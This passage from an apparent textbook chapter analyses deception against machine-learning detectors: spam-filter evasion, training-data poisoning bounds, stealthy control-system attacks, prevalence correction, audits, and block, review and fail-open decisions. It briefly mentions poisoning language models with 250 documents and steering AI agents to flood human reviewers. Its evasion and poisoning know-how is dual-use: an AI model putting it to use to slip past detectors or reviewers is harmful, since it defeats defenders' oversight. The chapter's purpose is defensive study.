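Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) drew such curves for eight spam filters in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Each filter used one of two standard learning methods and between 1,000 and 20,000 words as features. The simulated attacker knew each filter's weights and could add or disguise a limited number of words per message. All eight filters performed about equally well without an attack, but their performance fell at very different rates under attack. One filter that used 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, but changing 30 to 50 words per message was enough to get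 all the spam past any of the eight.

The performance curves of two detectors can cross as the share of poisoned training data grows. Biggio and colleagues tuned an intrusion detector to fit its training data either closely or loosely. The close fit performed slightly better on clean data but fell behind once about 1% of the training data was poisoned. The loose fit's performance hardly changed until the poisoned share exceeded 30%. To choose between them, a defender has to estimate how much of the training data an attacker could supply.

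An attacker with perfect knowledge never does worse by having more changes available, because he can leave some unused. Less informed attackers can make too many changes, as in Cloudflare's experiment, where 1,000 planted comments made malicious scripts easier to detect.

The size of the effect depends on which performance measure the researcher chooses. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added one innocent word to each spam message in a test collection. The share of spam that their filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, but its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 76.1%, because most of the mail was legitimate and the attack didn't touch it. (They also report a false alarm rate of 68%, which must be a misprint for 6.8%, since a filter with that many false alarms couldn't be 88.6% accurate.)

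The level of deception depends on the attack. Biggio and colleagues studied a system that checks both a person's face and fingerprint. At one setting, it accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. They calculated that it would accept 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the user's face and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Testing only the face attack would therefore have greatly underestimated the danger, though they acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

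### Cost

For evasion, the cost of deception is

cost(x) = the smallest c(x, x′) over all x′ that the system accepts and that still serve the attacker's purpose

If x is the original input and x′ is a disguised version, c(x, x′) is the effort needed to turn x into x′. This effort could be measured in dollars, hours, changed features or test inputs. An evaluation curve also shows the effort needed to reach a given evasion rate. For example, getting all the spam past Biggio and colleagues' filters took 30 to 50 changed words per message.

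Defenders can use the cost of a disguise to predict who will attack them. A $5,000 disguise deters someone who expects to gain $100, but not someone who expects to gain $1 million.

#### A minimum cost for poisoning

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the attacker's work function, the effort an attack requires. Their example is a simple detector that represents each network event as a point. It classifies an event as normal if the point lies within a distance R of the average of its training points, and it retrains on the events it has accepted. To get an intrusion outside this sphere accepted, an attacker has to move the centre towards it, which is done most efficiently by adding points at the edge of the sphere.

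If the training set contains n points, one more point at distance R moves the average by R/(n + 1). Starting from N honest points, M attack points can therefore move the centre by at most

R/(N + 1) + R/(N + 2) + … + R/(N + M) ≤ R × ln((N + M)/N)

To move the centre by D times the radius, the attacker thus needs

M ≥ N × (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 honest points, the attacker needs at least 1,719 attack points to move the average by one radius, 6,390 for two and 19,086 for three. The number grows exponentially with distance because the attacker's earlier points also make the average harder to move.

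An attacker who waits through more rounds of retraining needs fewer points. If the training set starts empty, moving the centre by three radii takes at least 27 points when the detector retrains four times, and at least 10 when it retrains ten times.

The exponential growth depends on the detector never discarding data, but many systems discard old data to keep up with concept drift. If the detector kept only its latest 1,000 points, an attacker who supplied every new one could move the centre by three radii with about 1,700 points instead of 19,000. Real attackers rarely supply all the new data, though, and legitimate points would pull the centre back.

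Barreno and colleagues also cite a more general limit that Kearns and Li proved. If a learner has to keep its error rate below ε whatever the attacker does, the attacker's share of the training data must in general be less than ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. This is a worst-case result, so a particular system may tolerate more.

#### Problems with measuring cost

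A measurement of how hard a classifier is to evade reflects only the best attack found so far. PAD-SMA, the defended Android classifier, seemed hard to evade until researchers tried a new attack on it.

The cost also depends on how often the attacker can reuse the work. Suppose that developing a disguise takes $5,000 of labour and that each disguised file then costs one cent. An attacker who sends one file pays about $5,000 for it, while an attacker who sends 100,000 pays six cents per file. If the developer publishes the disguise, other attackers pay only one cent per file.

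### Statistical distance

A defender may have many items from one source and want to know whether the source is honest. How many items this takes depends on how different honest and deceptive data are. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an observation x has probability P(x) in honest data and Q(x) in deceptive data,

D(P‖Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

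The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and otherwise positive. It isn't a true distance, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ.

Suppose that 10% of honest emails and 20% of deceptive ones contain a link to a newly registered website. Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.037

The Chernoff–Stein lemma connects this number with detection. Suppose the defender examines n independent emails from one sender, using a test with a fixed false alarm rate. As n grows, the lowest possible chance of missing a deceptive sender falls roughly as

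chance of a miss ≈ e^(−n × D(P‖Q))

To reduce this chance to 5%, n × D must be about 3 (since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), which takes about 80 emails. If the attacker puts such links in only 12% of the emails, the divergence falls to about 0.002, and the defender needs about 1,500 emails.

These first-order approximations understate the chance of a miss in small samples. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) presents a more accurate formula that goes back to Strassen. With a false alarm rate of 5%, this formula gives a chance of a miss of about 21% after 80 emails, and an exact calculation gives 18%. Reducing the chance to 5% actually takes about 135 emails, or about 2,600 if the attacker uses the links in 12% of them. In the paper's own example, which has 50 observations and stricter limits on false alarms, the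 first-order formula gives a chance of a miss of about one in a million, but the true figure is between 0.1% and 9.8%, depending on the limit.

The simple formula still compares the two attackers fairly well. By either calculation, the more cautious attacker forces the defender to collect nearly 20 times as many emails.

#### Stealthy attacks

Engineers use the same lemma to define how stealthy an attack on a control system is. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) models a controller that sends commands to a machine and uses noisy sensor readings to estimate what the machine is doing. The attacker secretly replaces the commands.

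They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than random guessing. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for any detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed limit, the false alarm rate falls no faster than about e^(−εk), where k is the number of readings. Because this definition limits the miss rate rather than the false alarm rate, the relevant divergence is D(Q‖P), which would be 0.044 instead of 0.037 in the email example.

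Bai and colleagues proved that an ε-stealthy attack must keep the average divergence per reading at or below ε in the long run. They then worked out how much damage such an attack can do. With one sensor, it can multiply the variance of the controller's prediction errors by at most v, where v is the solution of

v − ln v = 1 + 2ε, with v ≥ 1

For ε = 0.01, v is about 1.21, so the variance can rise by 21%. For ε = 0.0001, it can rise by 2%. An attacker who is a hundred times stealthier by this measure can still do about a tenth of the damage. In many systems the attacker can reach the limit knowing only the system's parameters and the commands he is replacing.

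If ε is 0, v is 1, so a strictly stealthy attacker does no damage. This result doesn't carry over to malware, because the model's damage appears in the same readings that the detector monitors, whereas a malicious file can match benign files on every feature a classifier records and still do harm.

The definition also gives the attacker a fresh allowance with every reading. The total divergence can keep growing, so a defender who waits long enough may detect the attack. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) therefore uses a stricter definition, which limits the advantage of any detector over guessing for all time, and shows that attacks can satisfy it in a large class of systems. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) uses a bound that holds for any number of readings:

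detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ √(1 − e^(−total divergence))

If each independent reading adds 0.001 to the KL divergence, then after 10 readings no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points. After 1,000 readings, the limit is 80 points. This bound suits short attacks better than the Chernoff–Stein lemma. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) likewise warns that KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over a limited period, but uses it because the exact error rates are hard to calculate.

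The distance also depends on what the detector examines. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calculates one divergence for all the measurements together and another for each measurement separately. An attack may leave each sensor's readings plausible on their own but change how they vary together. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern over time, where an attacker can be revealed by unusual prediction errors or by ordinary-looking errors that are correlated with earlier ones.

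Distance is a poor measure of harm because harmless drift can produce a large distance, while a very damaging attack may produce a small one. The defender also has to know Q, which describes attackers who may change their methods at any time.

### Prevalence

Counting alarms doesn't tell a defender how common deception is, because some alarms are false and some deception raises no alarm. If the two error rates are known, a simple correction is possible. Let b be the share of cases that are deceptive, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The detector then flags a share q of all cases:

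q = d·b + f·(1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (q − f) / (d − f)

Rogan and Gladen derived this formula for medical tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when d equals f. The detector is then as likely to flag an honest case as a deceptive one, so its alarms contain no information about prevalence.

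In the earlier example of 10,000 files, the detector raised 179 alarms with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The correction recovers the right answer:

b = (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.01, or 100 deceptive files

Now suppose that attackers adapt until the detector catches only 20% of their files. It flags 20 of the 100 deceptive files and the same 99 honest ones, for a total of 119 alarms. A defender who still assumes a detection rate of 80% calculates

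b = (0.0119 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0024, or about 24 deceptive files

Deception seems to have fallen by three quarters, but its actual level is unchanged and four times as many deceptive files get through. The formula is correct, but it uses an out-of-date detection rate. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates ways to track a pandemic, states that the estimate is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics stay constant. Unlike a virus, an adaptive attacker studies the test in order to evade it, so those characteristics may change.

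The estimate is also sensitive to the false alarm rate when deception is rare. If that rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the original 179 alarms would imply 37 deceptive files instead of 100. Even if both rates were exact, chance would often move the estimate by 10 or 20 files in either direction. If there are fewer alarms than the false alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero.

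*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers how to include uncertainty about the test's accuracy in the estimate, which would give the defender a range instead of a single number. But the range would still be wrong if the test's accuracy had been measured on last year's attacks.

### Finding the deception that detectors miss

To correct the estimate of 24 files, the defender needs evidence that doesn't depend on the old detection rate.

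#### Random audits

The most direct method is to audit a random sample of the files that the detector did not flag. Before the attackers adapted, 20 of the 9,821 unflagged files were deceptive. Afterwards, 80 of 9,881 were. An audit of 500 unflagged files would find about one deceptive file before the change and about four after it. If the audit finds four, the defender can estimate that 4/500 of the unflagged files, or about 79, are deceptive. Adding the 20 deceptive files that investigators confirmed among the flagged files gives an estimated total of 99.

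Audits take a lot of analyst time when deception is rare. If examining a file thoroughly takes an hour, 500 files would occupy one analyst for about three months. Even if none of the 500 turns out to be deceptive, the defender can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 0.6%, which could still mean nearly 60 deceptive files in 10,000.

The defender can improve the odds of finding deceptive files by sampling suspicious files more heavily, as long as the estimate corrects for the different sampling rates. For example, suppose the defender audits 10% of the files just below the alarm threshold and 1% of the rest. Each deceptive file found in the first group counts as 10 in the estimate, and each one in the second group counts as 100. Attackers must not be able to predict which files the defender will audit.

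Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 1% of honest files as deceptive, an audit of 500 will produce about five false discoveries, more than the four real ones. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machines, accounts for such errors by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to its human reviewers' judgments. It assumes that reviewers wrongly report faults in 5% to 10% of clear cases but in 15% to 30% of a group with many hard cases, so it corrects each group separately. Disguised files are likely to be hard cases.

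#### Planted test cases

Defenders can also send their own deceptive files through the system and count how many it detects. Barreno and colleagues proposed a similar test that uses known intrusions and variants of them to reveal poisoning after a detector retrains.

Suppose the defender plants 50 files and the detector catches 10. The detection rate is then about 20%, and the corrected estimate is

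b = (0.0119 − 0.01) / (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.01

This again gives 100 files. But with only 50 planted cases, the detection rate could plausibly range from 11% to 33%, so the number of deceptive files could be between about 60 and 190.

Planted cases take much less work than audits because the defender already knows the right answers, but they have to resemble what attackers are doing now. If the defender plants files with last year's disguises, the detector may still catch 80% of them, and the estimate will stay at 24 even if more of the current attacks get through. Random audits don't have this problem because they sample real attacks.

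#### Overlap between detectors

With two detectors, the overlap between their discoveries gives an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. If detector A finds n₁ deceptive files, detector B finds n₂, and m files are on both lists, then

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Investigators first have to remove false alarms from both detectors' lists. Suppose detector A then has 60 deceptive files, detector B has 50, and 30 are on both lists. B has caught half of the files that A found. If B also catches half of all deceptive files, there are 100 in total. The two detectors have found 80 different files, so about 20 remain hidden.

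The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that a file that evades A is no more likely than other files to evade B. Attackers can violate this assumption with a disguise that defeats both detectors. Suppose 50 of 100 deceptive files have such a disguise, and each detector catches 40 of the other 50, with 32 in common. The estimate is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which leaves out all the disguised files. Two detectors that use different evidence, such as a file's code and its behaviour when it runs, are more likely to be independent than two classifiers with the same training data. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses the same difficulty in epidemiology, when every available test is imperfect.

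Overlap between detectors is best for showing that the current count is too low. If the detectors find few files in common, much deception probably remains hidden, but a large overlap could mean either that little is hidden or that both detectors miss the same files.

### Loss

Loss compares the defender's results with and without the deception:

loss = expected cost with shaped evidence − expected cost with undistorted evidence

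Suppose a classifier would catch 80 of 100 malicious files if they were undisguised, but catches only 20 because they are disguised. If each file that gets through does $2,000 of damage, the 60 additional misses cost the defender $120,000. Loss, unlike the detection rate, can also be measured for systems that don't flag anything. In the security game with targets A and B, the attacker doubled the defender's loss from 1/4 to 1/2 by feigning equal interest in both targets.

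Loss is the natural measure for deciding how much to spend on defence, but it depends on what would have happened without the deception. In the example, the attacker sends the same 100 files with or without a disguise. If he would not have sent them undisguised, because the classifier catches 80% of undisguised files, then the deception caused all 80 files to get through, and the loss is $160,000.

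Defending against deception also costs money. PAD-SMA's false alarm rate was 7.3 percentage points higher than the undefended network's. If a company checks 9,900 harmless apps and each false alarm costs $50 in analyst time, the extra false alarms would cost about $36,000, even if nobody attacks.

To forecast future losses, the defender also has to predict how attackers will respond to a defence. Game models do this by giving each side its own costs. Rios Insua and colleagues object that these models usually assume each side knows the other's costs (common knowledge), which is unrealistic when attackers try to conceal information. They propose that the defender treat the attacker's behaviour as uncertain and use Bayesian methods to choose the best response. That seems more realistic, but the accuracy of the forecast still depends on the defender's guesses about the attacker.

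Averages can also mislead when one rare success, such as the theft of a customer database, would cause most of the damage.

### Can one index combine them?

Suppose a company receives 10,000 files, including some from two attackers. One attacker sends 500 files with a cheap, mass-produced disguise. The other sends five files, disguised by hand to target the finance department. The disguises lower the classifier's detection rate from 80% to 70% for the first attacker's files and from 80% to 10% for the second's. Each file that gets through does $50 of damage if it came from the first attacker and $100,000 if it came from the second.

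| Measure | Bulk campaign | Tailored campaign | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 10 points | 70 points | Which classifier to use |
| Cost per file | $0.05 | $5,000 | Which attackers to prepare for |
| Statistical distance per file | 0.037 | 0.002 | How much data to collect before testing for deception |
| Prevalence | 5% | 0.05% | How many analysts to hire, and how far to trust an alarm |
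| Loss | $2,500 | $350,000 | How much to spend on defence |

The bulk campaign ranks higher than the tailored campaign on prevalence and distance but lower on effect and loss. Cost can't settle which is more deceptive, because it isn't clear whether a higher cost should raise or lower the level of deception. A high cost means that the attacker puts more effort into the deception, but also that fewer people have the means to attempt it.

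Adding the five numbers into one index would require converting percentages, dollars and divergences to a common scale and giving each a weight. Whoever built the index could rank either campaign first by changing the weights. Someone who saw only the total also couldn't tell whether the company needed more analysts or a different classifier.

Some of the measures do combine naturally. For evasion, if the attacker would send the same files anyway,

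loss = number of cases × prevalence × effect × damage per miss

For the bulk campaign, this is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $50 = $2,500. A dollar index is therefore reasonable if the only question is how much the current deception costs.

Distance and cost affect what happens next, although they are not part of this product. At the distances in the table, a test that compares the files with honest ones would need about 135 files to recognise the bulk campaign reliably, and the attacker has sent 500. It would need about 2,600 to recognise the tailored campaign, which consists of five, so the company would have to find that campaign by examining individual files.

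Cost shows how easily each attacker could expand their campaign. For $5,000, the second attacker could send one more tailored file, which would add $70,000 to the company's expected loss. The first attacker could spend the same amount to send another 100,000 files, which would add $500,000.

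## Choosing a response to suspected deception

When a deception detector flags a file or batch of data, a person or program has to decide what to do with it, usually without knowing whether the flag is correct. The best choice depends on how likely deception is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When blocking beats allowing

The detector in the earlier example raised 179 alarms on 10,000 files, and 80 of the alarms were right. Let p be the probability that a flagged file is deceptive, M the cost of a missed attack and W the cost of a wrongful block. The expected cost of each choice is

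- blocking: (1 − p) × W
- allowing: p × M

Blocking is therefore cheaper when

M / W > (1 − p) / p

With p = 80/179, the right-hand side is 99/80, or about 1.24. A company should block flagged files if a missed attack does more than about 1.24 times as much harm as a wrongful block, even though most of the alarms are false.

The same rule gives a threshold for p of W / (W + M). If a missed attack costs $2,000 and a wrongful block costs $100, the threshold is 100/2,100, or 4.8%. A flagged file is deceptive with probability 45%, far above the threshold, so the company should block it. An unflagged file is deceptive with probability 20/9,821, or 0.2%, so the company should allow it.

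#### Adding human review

Now suppose the company can also pay an analyst $50 to examine a file, and that the analyst is always right.

| Choice | Expected cost per flagged file |
|---|---|
| Allow | 0.447 × $2,000 = $894 |
| Block | 0.553 × $100 = $55 |
| Review | $50 |

Review is the best choice, but only by a small margin. A review that costs R is better than allowing when p is above R/M and better than blocking when p is below 1 − R/W, so here it is the best choice for any p between 2.5% and 50%. If a review cost more than about $95, it would never be the best choice.

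Human review is not always the cautious choice, because analysts also make mistakes. If they miss 10% of the deceptive files they examine, each review adds an expected loss of 0.447 × 0.10 × $2,000, or $89. This brings the total to $139, much more than the cost of blocking. For review to cost less than blocking in this example, analysts would have to miss fewer than about 0.6% of deceptive files.

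The best response can also change when attackers adapt. When the detection rate in the example fell to 20%, only 20 of 119 alarms were correct, so p fell to 17%. Blocking a flagged file then costs $83 on average, so a reliable $50 review is better.

### What each response repairs

Blocking and allowing are not the only options, and some responses repair more than a single verdict.

#### Abstaining and escalating

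A system can decline to decide and pass the input to an analyst. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that does this when its models are uncertain. Researchers examined 4,600 of the uncertain cases and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring images. Escalation therefore does bring real evasion to analysts' attention, although they had to look at 46 pages for each altered one. (Some of the other 45 may have been ordinary phishing pages, which were also worth catching.)

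Sending a suspicious input to an analyst corrects the verdict on that input but doesn't change the model. It also takes analysts' time and delays the decision. It fails when the disguise makes the model confident in a wrong verdict, because the input then never reaches an analyst.

#### Giving a source less weight

Suppose a website mentions 90% of the software flaws that attackers exploit and 10% of the others. A mention then multiplies the odds of exploitation by 9. But if there is a 10% chance that an attacker controls the site and has it mention every flaw, the multiplier is

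(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.91 / 0.19 ≈ 4.8

If the chance of manipulation is 50%, the multiplier is only 1.7. So even a modest suspicion should greatly reduce a source's weight, though not necessarily to zero.

Giving a suspected source less weight limits the damage if it has been manipulated, but its honest warnings also count for less. An attacker may want that effect, and could post obvious falsehoods on a useful site to discredit it.

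Defenders can also limit the influence of every source without deciding which to suspect. NIST lists defences that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and let the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to force a tie, which takes at least 20 poisoned examples. But each model learns from only 1% of the data, and an attacker with 250 poisoned documents, as in the language model experiments, could reach all 100 models.

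#### Quarantining data and restoring an earlier model

If a system has learned from false data, correcting individual verdicts does not remove the cause of the errors. The defender has to stop training on the suspect data, restore a version of the model from before the data arrived, and retrain it on data that seem trustworthy. NIST describes poisoning attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the scanning service VirusTotal. These attacks relied on the systems continuing to learn from new data. Microsoft took Tay down less than a day after it began talking to Twitter users.

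NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces an error made after deployment to the training examples that caused it. This helps the defender decide what to remove and how far back to go.

Restoring an old model discards everything learned since, including from legitimate data about new attacks. This loss can be serious where concept drift is fast, as it was for Android malware. The repair also fails if the poisoning predates the restored version, or if the source of the poisoned data also supplies the new training data. If the problem was evasion rather than poisoning, the older model may be even easier to evade.

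#### Falling back on a simpler rule

A defender who no longer trusts a model can switch to a rule that has fewer inputs an attacker can manipulate. For instance, a company might stop using an exploit forecaster and instead repair flaws in order of their severity scores.

Even under the strongest simulated attack, the Twitter-based classifier of Sabottke and colleagues was more than twice as precise as severity scores alone. By that measure, a company would do better to keep using the poisoned classifier than to fall back on severity scores. A better fallback would drop the tweets and keep all the features from vulnerability databases, which the simulated attackers couldn't change.

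Switching from the classifier to a simpler rule may make sense when the attacker wants the classifier to miss one particular flaw. Switching fails if the attacker can manipulate the simpler rule too, or provoked the switch because that rule is easier to beat.

#### Seeking evidence the attacker doesn't control

The last option is to collect better evidence before deciding. An analyst might run a suspicious file in a sandbox, check its digital signature or phone the supposed sender of an email. These checks can correct a verdict whatever disguise the attacker used, but each takes time and money. They fail if the attacker also controls the new evidence, for example with malware that does nothing harmful in a sandbox.

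A check is worth running only if its result could change what the company does. Suppose that 10% of deceptive files and 95% of honest ones pass a sandbox test, and that the company can only block or allow. If a flagged file passes, the probability that it is deceptive falls from 45% to about 8%. This is still above the 4.8% threshold for blocking, so the company would block the file whether it passed or failed. The test would be useful only if fewer than about 6% of deceptive files passed it.

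### Choosing what to verify

An insurer can't check every statement in every application, so it has to choose which ones to verify. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) work out how to choose when the insurer knows almost nothing about who might lie.

In their model, the prediction function f is fixed and public. The predictor and the attacker then act in this order:

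1. The predictor chooses a defence β, such as verifying the applicant's age, and publishes it.
2. The attacker sees f, β and her own true data x.
3. She chooses a change α from the set of changes that β leaves possible.
4. The predictor receives x + α and predicts f(x + α).

The predictor's loss is the distance between f(x + α) and f(x), which is what it would have predicted from honest data. It never observes this loss because it never sees x. It also doesn't know what the attacker wants or how much effort she will make. It knows only the limits on what she can change. It therefore chooses the β that minimises the worst possible loss:

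minimise over β the maximum of ‖f(x + α) − f(x)‖ over all x and all α that β allows

Alfeld and colleagues prove that the predictor can defend against one hypothetical attacker who wants to move the prediction as far as possible, instead of considering every aim an attacker could have. This hypothetical attacker chooses the most damaging change available, so no real attacker can do more damage. A real attacker could do just as much damage, because the prediction they want might be the one this change produces.

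#### A worked example

Their example is a forecaster who predicts a stock's price on Friday and Saturday from its prices on Wednesday and Thursday:

- Friday = 1.5 × Thursday − 1.0 × Wednesday
- Saturday = 1.5 × Friday − 1.0 × Thursday = 1.25 × Thursday − 1.5 × Wednesday

The attacker can change the two reported prices, but the squares of her changes must sum to at most 1. The forecaster can verify the price for one of the two days, and his loss is the sum of the squared shifts in his two predictions.

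If he verifies Wednesday, the attacker can change Thursday by 1, for a loss of 1.5² + 1.25², or about 3.8. If he verifies Thursday, she can change Wednesday by 1, for a loss of 1.0² + 1.5², or 3.25. He should therefore verify Thursday. With no verification, she would raise Thursday by about 0.74 and lower Wednesday by about 0.68, for a loss of about 6.9, so verifying Thursday cuts the worst-case loss by just over half.

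For any linear predictor, the shift in the prediction depends only on the attacker's change, not on the true prices, so the forecaster can choose a defence before any data arrive. When the limits on the attacker are quadratic, a standard matrix calculation finds the worst attack quickly.

#### Futures markets and random models

Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on daily prices from ten futures markets, including gold, natural gas and the Russian rouble. For each market they used about a month of prices to fit a model that predicts seven days from the previous five. They then calculated the loss from the worst possible attack, both with no defence and with the best single day verified. Verification reduced this loss by 78% for the rouble and by more than 97% for silver, with the other markets in between.

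In all ten markets the best day to verify was the last one, which also had the largest weight in the model. To find out whether either fact gives a reliable shortcut, they generated 10,000 random models. Verifying the day with the largest weight was best in 55% of them, and verifying the last day was best in 49%. In 24%, neither was best. Both rules are better than picking one of five days at random, but a defender who can do the full calculation has little reason to rely on them. (The percentages count how often a shortcut finds the best day, not how much worse its choice is when it doesn't.)

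The reductions of 78% to 97% were calculated for a worst-case attacker, and nobody tested them by trying to manipulate a working forecaster. The calculations also assume perfect verification. The loss grows with the square of the limit on the size of an attacker's changes, so the method is unlikely to help much where attackers, such as malware authors, can make changes of almost any size. The formula leaves out the price of verification, so it helps a company choose a defence but not decide whether to pay for one.

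Still, the defence doesn't need a detector or a secret, and neither do the policies of Gan and colleagues that make imitation unprofitable.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker

The worst case may be very unlikely. Suppose the forecaster believes that 80% of attackers can change only Wednesday's price and 20% can change only Thursday's. Verifying Wednesday's price gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 3.8, or about 0.8, while verifying Thursday's gives 0.8 × 3.25, or 2.6. He should therefore verify Wednesday's price, even though verifying Thursday's would minimize the worst-case loss.

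Adversarial risk analysis, the Bayesian method that Rios Insua and colleagues recommend, makes decisions in this way. The defender goes through three steps:

1. She describes the attacker's decision, including what he wants, what he knows and what he can change.
2. She puts probabilities on the parts she doesn't know, draws many possible attackers at random and calculates each one's best attack. The results give her a probability for each attack under each defence.
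3. She chooses the defence with the best average result over those attacks.

If the attacker can't see the defence, the defender also has to guess what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop this chain at the point where the defender has no more information, and there they use a distribution that favours no particular answer.

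#### Correcting for an added word

Their spam experiment shows what the method changes. Suppose the word "meeting" appears in 20% of legitimate messages and 2% of unaltered spam. An ordinary Bayesian filter treats it as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If the defender thinks that a spammer who hasn't used the word would add it 40% of the time, its frequency in spam becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.40 ≈ 0.41

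The word is now twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so it counts against the message.

Rios Insua and colleagues tested a filter that corrects in this way for every change a spammer might have made to a message. Against their one-word attack, this filter missed about 18% of the spam, while the ordinary filter missed 50%. Its accuracy was 91.9%, higher than the ordinary filter's without any attack. They suggest that allowing for an attacker also stops the filter from fitting its training data too closely.

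However, the test used the same kind of attack that the corrected filter is designed to counter, so it doesn't show what happens when the defender guesses wrong. In the "meeting" example, a defender who greatly overestimates how often spammers add the word will block legitimate messages about meetings. The method also needs a model of how often each message would occur in spam and in legitimate mail, and Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that simple models of this kind ignore connections between words. As of 2020, they knew of no use of the method against malware.

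The choice between the two approaches depends on how well the defender knows the attackers. A bank with records of thousands of frauds can estimate what fraudsters usually do. The worst-case calculation is safer for a company that fears one skilled intruder, because the company has no such records and an intruder who learns its estimates can choose an attack the company thought unlikely.

### When the response is the target

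Attackers can deliberately trigger an automatic response. In the early 2000s, researchers were building systems that detected new worms and automatically wrote signatures, patterns that a filter uses to recognise and block malicious traffic. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make such a system write signatures that match normal traffic, which the filter then blocks. They called this an allergy attack because the defence itself does the damage.

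One obvious remedy is to test each new signature on a collection of normal traffic and discard it if it matches, but *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) describes two attacks that get around this check. In experiments with two signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa, the attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. Any collection of normal traffic is incomplete. For example, traffic recorded last week can't include the address of a news story that a site will publish tomorrow. Polygraph and Hamsa are now about twenty years old, but any system that automatically blocks traffic in response to alarms could have the same weakness.

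Attackers can also change whether blocking is worthwhile by provoking false alarms. If an attacker makes the detector in the file example raise 500 extra alarms on harmless files, only 80 of 679 alarms are correct. Blocking is then worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least 7.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block, up from 1.24 times. A company can limit the damage by capping the share of traffic that an automatic rule may block without a person's approval.

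#### Flooding the reviewers

Attackers can also overwhelm the people who approve blocks. ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review.

Suppose a company's analysts can examine 200 files a day and normally receive 179, of which 80 are deceptive. An attacker then sends 321 harmless files that look suspicious, bringing the total to 500. If the analysts choose files at random, they examine 40% of them and leave 48 of the deceptive ones unexamined. If the company delivers the unexamined files, it loses $2,000 for each deceptive one, or $96,000. If it blocks them, it loses nothing on the attacker's decoys but $100 on each of about 59 files that somebody wanted, or $5,900.

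Analysts can do better by starting with the files with the highest expected loss and limiting how many reviews any one source can trigger. This limit is weak when sources are cheap, as Twitter accounts were in 2015. When the queue is full, the $50 price is also misleading, because every extra review displaces another.

#### A refusal is not a clean verdict

Tricks like GuardBreaker work only if other software lets content through when a scanner refuses to give a verdict. The simplest remedy is to record "no verdict" as a separate result.

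A refusal can even be evidence of an attack. If 1% of files are malicious, and a scanner refuses to analyse 2% of malicious files and 0.1% of honest ones, then a refused file is malicious with probability

0.01 × 0.02 / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 17%

With the costs used above, this is well over the threshold for blocking.

### Failing open or failing closed

A system fails closed if it blocks whatever it can't assess, and fails open if it lets such things through. The main argument for failing closed is that attackers can cause failures on purpose. If a mail server delivers every attachment that crashes its scanner, an attacker can simply crash the scanner instead of having to fool it.

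The main argument against shutting down when a scanner fails is that attackers may want the shutdown. If a hospital blocks all incoming files whenever its scanner stops, attackers can cut it off from its laboratories by stopping the scanner. In addition, most failures are accidents, so a failure alone may be weak evidence of an attack.

During an accidental outage, a file has only the ordinary 1% chance of being malicious. Allowing it costs $20 on average and blocking it costs $99, so failing open is better. A refusal that affects one file is much stronger evidence. It puts the chance at 17%, above the 4.8% at which blocking becomes the better choice. If attackers learn to cause outages and then send their files, the chance could pass 4.8% during an outage too, and failing closed would then be better.

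These calculations assume that every wrongful block costs $100, but blocking all of a company's email for a day could cost far more per message than blocking one invoice. However, many systems can delay the decision. If holding an honest file for an hour costs $5, holding every file during an outage is cheaper than delivering or rejecting them all. A mail server can hold messages, but a system that stops network attacks within milliseconds usually can't wait.

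A single default for all failures is a poor policy. Holding or blocking is usually right when one input fails and the rest of the system works. When everything fails at once, the organisation needs a plan it made in advance for that service.

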